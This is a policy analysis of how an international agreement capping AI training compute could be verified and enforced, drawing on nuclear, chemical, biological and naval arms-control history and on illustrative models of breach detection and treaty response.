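Nuclear inspectors have found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Under New START, a host could put a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The cost also looks manageable. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits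 on AI chips would be no worse than those already overcome under nuclear treaties. That preparation includes finishing development of the chips described earlier, which can prove compliance without revealing secrets.

The nuclear record also supports starting with modest checks that can expand. In the early 1990s, the world learned that Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon, partly by working in buildings next to ones that the IAEA inspected. Inspectors had been allowed to check only declared facilities. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA investigate suspected secret sites, but each state had to ratify it separately and many never have. Baker therefore recommends giving an AI inspectorate flexible powers from the start. Even the stronger nuclear system depends on intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states.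 In three, it learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it was using special powers after a war.

Uranium is in some ways easier to police than chips. The uranium in a power station can't fuel a bomb until someone enriches it much further, which takes time, special machines and a place to run them. Enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can find later, and sampling for such particles exposed undeclared nuclear material at three Iranian sites. A chip can answer customers' questions and then train a prohibited model without any physical change, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent to the particles. A ban on weapons-grade uranium also has almost no effect on the public, whereas a compute agreement would control the same chips that hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses increasingly use.

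Other differences favour a compute agreement. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, while many countries have uranium. Hidden chips become outdated within years, but hidden plutonium stays usable for generations.

The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon, which means every one, three or twelve months. A large stock of chips could pass the 10²⁵ ceiling in about three days, so monthly visits would be nearly useless and inspectors would need meters or other equipment running all the time.

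### Why nuclear powers can tolerate some cheating

If Russia had secretly kept 150 warheads above the New START limit, the United States would still have had hundreds of warheads on submarines that Russia couldn't find, enough to destroy Russia in return. The extra 150 would have breached the treaty but would hardly have changed what either side dared to do. Because of this margin, the United States could spend five years arguing about the INF missile, and both countries could keep observing New START's limits without inspections.

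The same margin made verification easier to accept. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were because their submarines would have survived an attack on the bases. A register of data centres would be more dangerous to share, because most of a country's computing power could be at the listed sites.

A state that complied with a compute ceiling would have no equivalent of those submarines. Once it discovered the cheating, it could use its own chips to start a large training run, but a rival with a finished model would already be ahead. Five years passed between the first public accusation over the INF missile and the end of that treaty. In that time, at the rate used earlier, a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 60 times the ceiling.

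How much this matters depends on what the extra computation makes possible. If a model trained on ten times the permitted compute gave China a somewhat better product and somewhat better military planning, the United States could tolerate the breach while it negotiated, much as it tolerated the Russian missile. If the model could help China disable American forces or quickly build still stronger systems, a few months might be too long to wait. Nuclear planners could estimate fairly well what 100 extra missiles would do, but nobody can yet estimate as well what a training run ten times larger than the last one would produce.

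## What the chemical and biological weapons bans show about powerful violators

Under New START, each side kept enough warheads to tolerate some cheating. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons leave a complying state no such reserve, because it must destroy any it has. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban on a huge scale. Syria broke the chemical weapons ban, and many governments accuse Russia of breaking it too. No state has withdrawn from either treaty.

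### The Soviet programme under the 1972 ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. The Soviet Union also had a veto in the Security Council, so it could block any action on a complaint against it.

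Soviet leaders expanded their programme just as the treaty came into force. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that about 60,000 people worked for the whole programme at its peak in the late 1980s. Its plants could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime, and its scientists also worked on plague and smallpox. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured American sites in December 1991. Without inspectors, neither government had a good way to correct such a belief.

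In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The Reagan administration weakened its credibility by also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" used in South-East Asia. Several scientists later identified the samples as bee droppings.

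Much better evidence came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, ordered it to stop and acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to each other's sites, but these ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The United States says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

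Proposals for verifying a compute agreement rely partly on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet no senior member defected until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. A secret training project would need far fewer people.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived Soviet cheating mainly because the United States didn't want biological weapons back. President Richard Nixon had given them up in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Withdrawing would therefore have gained the United States little, and would have made it harder to condemn the Soviet programme. Uncertainty about the cheating also helped, because by the time the evidence was strong, the Soviet Union was collapsing and its successor was willing to admit to the programme.

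Governments did not repair the Biological Weapons Convention after this episode. They negotiated for years over a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's existing procedures to accuse the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Russia proposed an investigation in the Security Council, but only Russia and China voted for it.

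### How the chemical ban deals with a suspected breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the biological ban lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague employs them, and the 193 parties elect a 41-member Executive Council to oversee the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* covers the investigation of a suspected breach, and Article XII covers the penalties:

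| Step | Timing | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A party asks another to clear up a suspicion | The accused has 10 days to answer | Nothing, but the answer may be worthless |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors may arrive 12 hours after the accused learns of the request | A three-quarters vote of the Council, within 12 hours |
| Suspension of treaty rights | After the accused misses a deadline set by the Council | Too few votes in the Conference, the meeting of all parties |
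| Collective measures, such as sanctions | No fixed time | Too few votes in the Conference, or states that ignore its recommendation |
| Referral to the United Nations | No fixed time | A veto in the Security Council |

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's draft uses much of this procedure but reverses the voting rule, so an inspection needs the consent of both great powers.

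The penalties are weaker than the inspection powers. The Conference can take away a violator's rights within the organisation, but it can only recommend sanctions, and it has no stated power to expel a member or end the treaty. According to the text published by the OPCW, a state can leave on 90 days' notice under an extraordinary-events clause much like the NPT's. Withdrawal doesn't release the state from older rules such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

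### Syria: four years from attack to penalty

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to the Arms Control Association. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure, avoiding the military strikes Western governments had threatened, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. By 2016 governments thought the programme was gone, but OPCW investigators later established that Syria had continued using chemical weapons since 2014, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

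The Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, had joined China in vetoing sanctions that February, and it later vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended in November.

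No state has a veto in the OPCW, so its members set up their own Investigation and Identification Team in 2018. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, the team found reasonable grounds in April 2020 to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

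Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, with 34 states abstaining and Russia, China and Iran among those opposed. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. The penalty was the first of its kind in the Convention's history and came four years after the attacks.

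There is little sign that losing its vote changed Syria's behaviour. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Syria began cooperating only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). If so, Syria had declared only about a fifth of its sites. Syria was a poor country at war, closely watched by several intelligence agencies. China or the United States could probably hide violations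 better.

The terms of the suspension became a problem once Syria cooperated. Syria was supposed to regain its rights only after completing everything the Council had demanded in 2020, but by late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised about its declaration were still open, Abdulghany writes. The Conference had already made an exception in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide based on progress so far and stated that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. A compute agreement could avoid the need for such an exception by letting a suspended party recover its rights in stages.

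### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in the Convention's first two decades. No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else.

The clearest opportunity to request a challenge inspection in Syria came in April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, since they already knew enough about the sites to name them in a request.

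OPCW inspectors had already made two visits to one of the three, the Barzah research centre, under a special arrangement and found nothing forbidden. But Syria had learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017 and, citing security, didn't admit the inspectors until 25 February. Syria could have moved a good deal in those five weeks, which is far more warning than a challenge inspection gives.

Greengarden discusses several reasons why states are reluctant to request an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused may respond by demanding inspections of the accuser's sites. It must also include the information behind the suspicion, which intelligence agencies may not want to reveal. If Syria had refused entry, the Convention's strongest tool would have failed at its first use. China, Iran and Russia have also argued that a state must exhaust all consultations before making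 a request. The European Union disagrees, and the Convention's text favours the EU's reading because it encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection.

He answers some of these worries. Several states could make the request together, so that no single state became the target of retaliation, and the Council could reject a retaliatory request as frivolous. He also counted twelve Council members likely to support an inspection of Syria, enough to prevent the others from blocking it. Masterson (2021) of the Arms Control Association likewise urged governments to set a precedent. Neither proposal could do much about a state that refuses to admit inspectors.

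Even a state that cooperates can delay an inspection. It may propose a smaller inspection area within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival and then negotiate for up to 72 hours at the boundary, after which the smaller area becomes final. In those four days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the ceiling in the imagined agreement. Delayed inspectors could still find traces of sarin or enriched uranium, but they might find no trace of a training run.

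Compute inspectors would do better to make many routine visits at short notice, choosing some sites at random, so that a visit to a data centre wouldn't imply an accusation. This wouldn't help with an undeclared building, because any visit there implies that the state has lied.

### The accusations against Russia

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded container. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and European laboratories found a similar agent in his blood. The OPCW confirmed the chemical findings in both cases but did not say who was responsible. Russia denied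 involvement in either.

In October 2021, 45 states used the clarification procedure in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to question Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten-day limit, but largely with questions of its own, and the procedure has no way to make a state give a useful answer.

The accusations over Ukraine are far more numerous. In March 2026 the Ukrainian delegation to the OPCW claimed more than 12,500 documented cases of Russia using munitions containing dangerous chemicals, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). The count later passed 13,300, according to *Over 13,300 cases of russia’s use of chemical agents on the battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. These figures come from one side in a war, but three OPCW missions did find riot-control agents,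 such as tear gas, in samples that Ukraine supplied. The Convention lets police use such agents but forbids them as a method of warfare. Finding them in the samples doesn't by itself show who used them.

Russia makes the reverse accusation. TASS's *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism* reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said in March that Ukraine was developing chemical weapons with foreign help and planning to stage incidents to incriminate Russian troops. On 25 November the Russian state agency Sputnik reported that Russia was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to examine its claims. Each country has therefore asked for technical assistance, which a state requests for itself, instead of demanding an inspection of the other.

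The Conference has not suspended any of Russia's rights. In October 2024 *OPCW Must Act Against Russia’s Chemical Weapons Program*, a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, complained that members had again failed to act. Russia has, however, lost its seat on the Executive Council through ordinary elections. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one too few. It lost again in 2024, in 2025 with 51 votes, and on 24 November 2026 with 46, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that a state which systematically violates the Convention "cannot oversee its implementation", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. Tarabrin blamed an unfair voting formula and complained that one group of allies now held more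 than a third of the seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*.

Because Council seats are elected, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can keep a suspected violator off the Council without first proving a breach. This would be impossible with the two-member Council that MIRI proposes. But Russia could accept losing its seat because the Convention matters little to its power, whereas a compute agreement would matter a great deal to the power of China or the United States.

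The elections also roughly measure reputational pressure, which Finke expects to be a great power's main reason to comply with a compute agreement. Russia's vote total fell by nearly a third between 2023 and 2026, while Ukraine's count of attacks kept rising. If the accusations are true, a damaged reputation has not been enough to stop such attacks by a government fighting a war it considers vital.

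### Answering a violation without the banned weapon

States once thought they needed chemical weapons of their own. When they joined the Geneva Protocol, many reserved the right to use gas against anyone who used it first, and the United States kept a large stockpile for this purpose through the Cold War. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush finally promised to give up even retaliation in kind once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. By then American commanders had other ways to punish a chemical attack. The United States responded to the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma with cruise missiles, and never had to consider whether complying with the Convention had left it defenceless.

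A compute agreement could survive in the same way if the United States could counter a secretly trained Chinese model without training a comparable one. For example, better security and many copies of its existing models might be enough to defend against cyberattacks. If they weren't, the agreement would work more like the Geneva Protocol, with each side limiting its training only as long as it could resume quickly.

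A compute ceiling would depend far more on two of its members than the chemical weapons ban depends on Syria. When Syria violated the ban, the 192 other states still had good reason to keep it, because most of them had nothing to fear from Syrian sarin.

The Soviet case is a closer match, because a superpower broke the treaty and its main rival stayed in. But the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a major war, and it gained little from them that anyone has identified. A secretly trained AI model, by contrast, could be useful as soon as its training finished.

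## When a suspected breach should open a review and when it should end the agreement

The parties to a compute agreement couldn't take four years to respond to a breach, as the OPCW's members did over Syria. But if they ended the agreement at the first suspicion, they would often end it by mistake. The agreement needs some events that open a review, a much smaller number that can end it, and milder responses in between.

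### How sure a government should be

Suppose American leaders suspect that China is cheating. As an illustration, say that ending the agreement would do the United States 2 units of harm, because a race would resume, while staying in it would do 10 units if China were cheating and none if it were not. If the chance of cheating is p, staying does 10p units of harm on average, so ending the agreement is better when p is above 20 per cent.

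The Americans put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent before any alarm. Their monitoring system catches 80 per cent of breaches, but it also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where China is complying. In 1,000 cases, China would be cheating in 50, and the system would catch 40 of them and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so after one alarm the chance of cheating is about 30 per cent.

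After an alarm, the chance of cheating is about 30 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold for leaving, so ending the agreement immediately looks justified, even though 70 per cent of such decisions would be mistakes. But the United States could send inspectors first. Suppose they would find 70 per cent of real breaches and never report one that didn't exist. In the 135 cases with an alarm, they would find 28 breaches and report nothing wrong in the other 107, including 12 where they missed a breach. After a clean inspection, the chance of cheating is therefore 12 in 107, or about 11 per cent. That is below the threshold, so the United States should stay.

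| Response to one alarm | Average cost in points |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3.0 |
| End the agreement immediately | 2.0 |
| Inspect, and end the agreement only if inspectors find a breach | 1.3 |

The last figure assumes that the inspection takes no time, but a cheating state would keep training while the others investigated. On these numbers, a review is still the better choice if, when there is a breach, the delay causes a loss of less than about 3.4 points, a third of the total loss from cheating. If the loss builds up evenly until the rival reaches the dangerous capability, the review has to finish in the first third of the time left.

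At the rate used earlier, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the alarm came at the start of the run, a review could take about 97 days. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the review would have to finish in less than ten days. Under MIRI's deadlines, inspectors could enter a building six days after a complaint, which might be fast enough for both sites. The three-month wait under general treaty law would be too slow for the larger one.

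If breakout were faster still, the Americans would do better to end the agreement at the first alarm. But under that rule, with one independent test a month and a 10 per cent rate of false alarms, an agreement that China kept perfectly would have only a 28 per cent chance of surviving its first year. Better monitoring would help more than a quicker termination clause. If false alarms fell to 1 per cent, a single alarm would mean an 81 per cent chance that China was cheating. The parties could also slow breakout by limiting how many chips each holds.

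The 20 per cent threshold would be higher for a government that feared a race more. If ending the agreement did 8 points of harm instead of 2, the United States should stay until it was 80 per cent sure of a breach. A government that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous should therefore be the most reluctant to end the agreement, and would do better to concentrate on stopping the secret project. The threshold also rises if China has already finished its model, because ending the agreement would then prevent less of the harm.

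### Five possible triggers

A trigger is more useful if the parties can tell when it has occurred and if a state that wants to leave can't easily produce it. None of the five main candidates is good in both respects:

| Trigger | Who would decide | Evidence | How a state that wants out could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China gives notice of withdrawal | The departing state | The notice | Threaten to leave in order to win concessions |
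| Proven breach | Inspectors establish the facts, and the other parties choose the response | Inspection reports and chip records | Break the ceiling so that the others end the agreement |
| Suspected breach | Any party could request a review | Heat, power use and intelligence | Exaggerate or invent a suspicion |
| Refusal of inspection | The inspectorate certifies the refusal | The request and the reply | Refuse entry, or demand entry to a site its rival can't open |
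| An outsider nears the limit | A technical body | Chip sales and construction | Help the outsider, then cite its progress |

A notice of withdrawal from either great power should open a review within days, because every other party would have to decide whether to withdraw too. The treaty should name the two states, since it could survive the loss of most of the others. A named state might give notice, obtain concessions and then revoke the notice. To discourage this, the treaty could let a state revoke its notice once and require the other parties' consent after that. Finke describes a stricter rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state in an armed conflict can't complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so great powers may find such a rule unacceptable.

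Proof of a breach is the strongest evidence, but it comes late. The United States and China would also both resist letting other countries judge whether they had cheated. They might find it easier to accept inspectors who only reported facts, such as how many chips a building held and how many operations those chips had performed. The other parties would then decide what to do. If a proven breach ended the agreement automatically, a state could get out of it by cheating, even though Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't let a violator invoke its own breach to end a treaty.

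A suspicion can arise much earlier, but in the example it is right less than a third of the time, so it should lead to questions and an inspection. Two alarms of the same quality would raise the chance of cheating to 77 per cent if they were independent. A satellite image and a whistleblower's report might be independent, but reports from two agencies relying on the same informant would not be. To discourage invented suspicions, the agreement could require the accuser to show its evidence to the technical body.

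Refusal of an inspection is the easiest trigger to verify, because inspectors need not know what is inside the building. Suppose 60 per cent of cheating governments would refuse an inspection, and 20 per cent of honest ones would too, to protect military secrets. Without an alarm, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating from 5 to 14 per cent, enough for a review but not for ending the agreement. After an alarm, it would raise the chance from 30 to 56 per cent. The agreement should therefore treat a refusal much more seriously if independent evidence points to the site. This would also make it harder for China to demand entry to an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expecting a refusal, and then claim the right to leave.

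Hiding a site could count as a refusal too. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids deliberate concealment that interferes with other parties' monitoring by satellite and similar means. A state that disguised the heat from a data centre would break this rule even if nobody could show what the chips were doing.

An outsider's progress is different because no party has done anything wrong. Finke's four-month notice period is meant for this case, but the parties could also raise the ceiling and keep the agreement. They would need to agree on which outsiders mattered. Koopmanschap and Barten note that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors become able to violate an agreement. By the same reasoning, more outsiders would become able to develop those capabilities, and after a few years there might always be one that justified a review.

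### The Washington treaty and its single notice

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any of its five members end it for all of them on two years' notice. Under Article XXIII, in the text on the online library ibiblio, all five had to meet within a year of that notice, so giving notice also opened a review.

Japan gave notice in December 1934. The treaty allowed it roughly three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish these ratios. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret but acknowledged that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". The parties met in London a year later, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

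Japan could have requested a review of the Washington Naval Treaty without ending it. Article XXI let any party call a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its security, but any amendment needed everyone's agreement. Britain and the United States could therefore have kept the naval ratios by refusing to change them. A right to a review may do little for a dissatisfied great power unless the other parties are under some pressure to compromise.

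Article XXIII gave the other four powers two years to prepare, and they did not have to remain bound while Japan built freely. But Italy, which had the smallest battle fleet of the five, could have ended the treaty just as easily. A similar clause in the imagined compute agreement would let any of the 42 parties end it. If drafters wanted such a clause at all, they should let only the United States and China invoke it.

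### The London treaty and building by outsiders

The London treaty of 1930 allowed a milder response to a threat from outside. France and Italy didn't accept its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so those limits bound only Britain, the United States and Japan. Article 21, reproduced by the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, let any of the three exceed its limits if it thought new shipbuilding by a power outside the three had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but it didn't need their permission. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

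Britain used this "escalator clause" in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that Britain was worried about the navies of countries outside the treaty, including more than 70 submarines under construction or planned in Europe. The United States said it would "very reluctantly" do the same.

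Japan's response was harder to classify. Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* records that Japan decided to keep 11,059 tons of extra destroyers and 15,598 tons of extra submarines, although Britain had added only destroyers. The United States reportedly protested, according to Papers Past's *Japanese Navy*, which noted that Britain had no surplus submarines to keep. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that British officials weren't very alarmed but couldn't see how Japan had reached its figures.

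In December Japan offered to invoke Article 21 itself to justify the submarines. It cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation", a much broader ground than new building by an outsider. In *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, the two American officials recorded that the United States accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of its own security needs, provided that it used Article 21. The United States gave up little by this, because the treaty's limits had only two weeks left to run. Still, the episode suggests that the conditions in such a clause may not restrain a party much if it judges its own case.

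A compute agreement could likewise allow a proportionate response, but have a technical body check the reason for it first. If a country outside the agreement acquired 50,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the body would confirm the number before any party could exceed the ceiling. The agreement would also need to define "proportionate". Otherwise, if China trained a larger model and the United States responded by building a million more chips, the two governments could argue about whether the response was proportionate as inconclusively as Britain and Japan argued about submarines.

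### A suspicion about Japanese battleships

In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty that limited the size and guns of warships but not their number. Article 25 applied when a country outside the treaty built ships above those limits. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a party that wanted to respond had to notify the others, and they would then try to agree on the smallest possible departure from the treaty. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

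Japan stayed outside this treaty, and by early 1938 it was reportedly building oversized battleships. On 12 February it refused to tell the United States what it was building, on the grounds that it belonged to no fair disarmament treaty (ibiblio reprints the refusal). American officials hesitated to use Article 25, objecting in a telegram of 8 March that they had no "completely convincing evidence" for doing so (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938).

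They used it anyway a few weeks later, together with Britain. In its note, quoted in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain explained that it had to regard the reports as "substantially correct" because Japan would not deny them. On 30 June the three parties signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 (State Department, *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*).

They were right to be suspicious. Japan had started building the Yamato in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons, so the new limit was still far too low to allow a ship that size. But the Yamato took four years to build, which gave them time to correct the limit. They had set it 138 days after Japan's refusal. In 138 days, a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the ceiling in the imagined agreement.

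### Responses between doing nothing and ending everything

A partial response makes it less urgent to decide whether a suspicion is true. Suppose, again for illustration, that the United States loses 0.6 points by responding this way, whether or not China is cheating, but that the response reduces the loss from Chinese cheating from 10 points to 4. If no further inspection is possible, the partial response is then the best choice when the chance of cheating is between 10 and 35 per cent. One alarm would justify it but would no longer justify ending the agreement. If China refused an inspection after an alarm, the chance of cheating would be 56 per cent, which would still justify ending the agreement. A clean inspection would leave the chance just above 10 per cent. A second, independent clean inspection would reduce it to less than 4 per cent, and the parties should then restore the agreement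 in full.

One option is matched suspension, in which each party may stop performing only the obligations that the suspected state has stopped performing. If China shut out American inspectors, the United States could shut out Chinese ones, but both would remain bound by the ceiling. If inspectors found that China had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, American laboratories could train one of the same size. The 1936 treaty allowed a looser version in wartime. A party at war could suspend any of its obligations, and if the others couldn't agree on a common response, each could suspend whichever obligations it chose. Once the fighting ended, the parties were supposed to set a date for restoring the limits. A compute agreement should set that date at the start of a suspension, when the parties might still agree on one.

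Matching would help China less, since it has far fewer chips. China might gain more from extra inspections of American data centres or from a temporary right to buy more chips.

The parties could instead raise the limit for everyone for a fixed period, for example to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 60 days. Nobody would have to prove who had cheated, and all 42 parties would still have the same rules. This suits a threat from outside the agreement particularly well, but as a response to cheating it would make the violator's training lawful. The parties would also keep any models they trained during the 60 days, so a false alarm could permanently advance AI. A government that wanted a higher limit would have a reason to raise a false alarm.

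With automatic measures, the parties vote on whether to stop a response instead of whether to start it. The three-month rule in Article 25 of the 1936 treaty worked roughly like this, and so did snapback in the Iran deal. In a compute agreement, an alarm could automatically lead to more inspections unless three-quarters of the council voted against them, so an accused great power couldn't block the inspections alone. Scher and colleagues propose a stronger measure for declared data centres. If their technical body decides it can't verify what the chips are doing, the state must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. If the state obeyed, this would stop a prohibited run without ending the agreement.

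Finally, the other parties could continue without the defector. If China left, the United States would probably not keep to the old ceiling for long. But the remaining members could raise the ceiling and still benefit from inspecting one another, keeping a register of chips and coordinating what they sell to China. The three powers in the 1936 naval treaty continued without Japan, although they had to loosen their limits little more than two years after signing.

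### Whether a breach should end the agreement automatically

The main argument for automatic termination is that a government might cheat because it expects a slow or divided response. In the earlier payoff example, a seven-month delay could make cheating worthwhile, and a dispute in the council could easily last that long. If a proven breach ended the agreement automatically, no veto or friendly state could protect the violator. The victim would also be free to respond even if its diplomats preferred to keep talking, as American diplomats did for years over the INF missile.

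Automatic termination wouldn't deter a state that wants the agreement to end. If Chinese leaders no longer wanted the compute ceiling, they could order one prohibited run, let inspectors find it and leave the agreement without serving a notice period. They could even blame a company for the run. Automatic termination might also discourage enforcement, because an inspector who reported a run 5 per cent above the ceiling could end an agreement that every government still wanted.

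As supporters could point out, the United States and China can already wreck the agreement by leaving it, so automatic termination would give them little new power over the ceiling. But it would also remove the notice period, the inspections and the register of chips when the other parties most needed information.

If a state cheats, it seems better to release the other parties from the ceiling automatically and decide later whether to terminate the agreement. The main risk to a cheating state is that its rivals will start training larger models, which they could do during a suspension. The violator should remain bound by the ceiling and by its duty to admit inspectors. A great power could ignore those duties, but it would have no legal excuse for doing so, and it could later return to compliance without negotiating a new treaty.

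### A timetable for a suspected American breach

Suppose that on 1 February 2029 an American agency secretly starts a training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents in Nevada. On 1 March a Chinese satellite detects unexplained heat from the building. The timetable below uses MIRI's deadlines for explanations and access, together with an automatic response like the ones above. The third column shows how much training the site would have completed if China's suspicion were correct:

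| Date in 2029 | Step | FLOP completed | What could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | China files a complaint | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | China might wait to protect its intelligence sources |
| 6 March | The United States must explain the building | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | A false but plausible explanation |
| 7 March | China requests an inspection | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | An American veto, if the council decides by consensus |
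| 8 March | Inspectors arrive | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | A refusal, or several days of argument over where they may go |
| 15 March | Inspectors report. If they found a breach or the United States refused entry, the limit for the other parties rises to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 60 days | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | A three-quarters vote of the council, without the two governments in dispute |
| 14 April | All parties meet to review the case | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | A boycott, if the meeting needs every party to be present |
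| 14 May | The parties restore the ceiling, extend the suspension or end the agreement | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | One friendly state, if the decision must be unanimous |

The site would pass the 10²⁵ ceiling within about a day of the complaint, so the procedure couldn't enforce that ceiling. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not finish until mid-November, six months after the final decision. If China fears a run of that size, it has time to wait for the inspection. On the illustrative numbers, China would put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent on 1 March. By 15 March, it would have lowered that estimate to 11 per cent after a clean inspection or raised it to 56 per cent after a refusal.

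An American veto on 7 March, which MIRI's consensus rule would allow, would be the most serious obstacle. Drafters could largely solve this by treating a veto by the accused state as a refusal of inspection. The United States could still keep inspectors out, but doing so would release China from the ceiling on 15 March.

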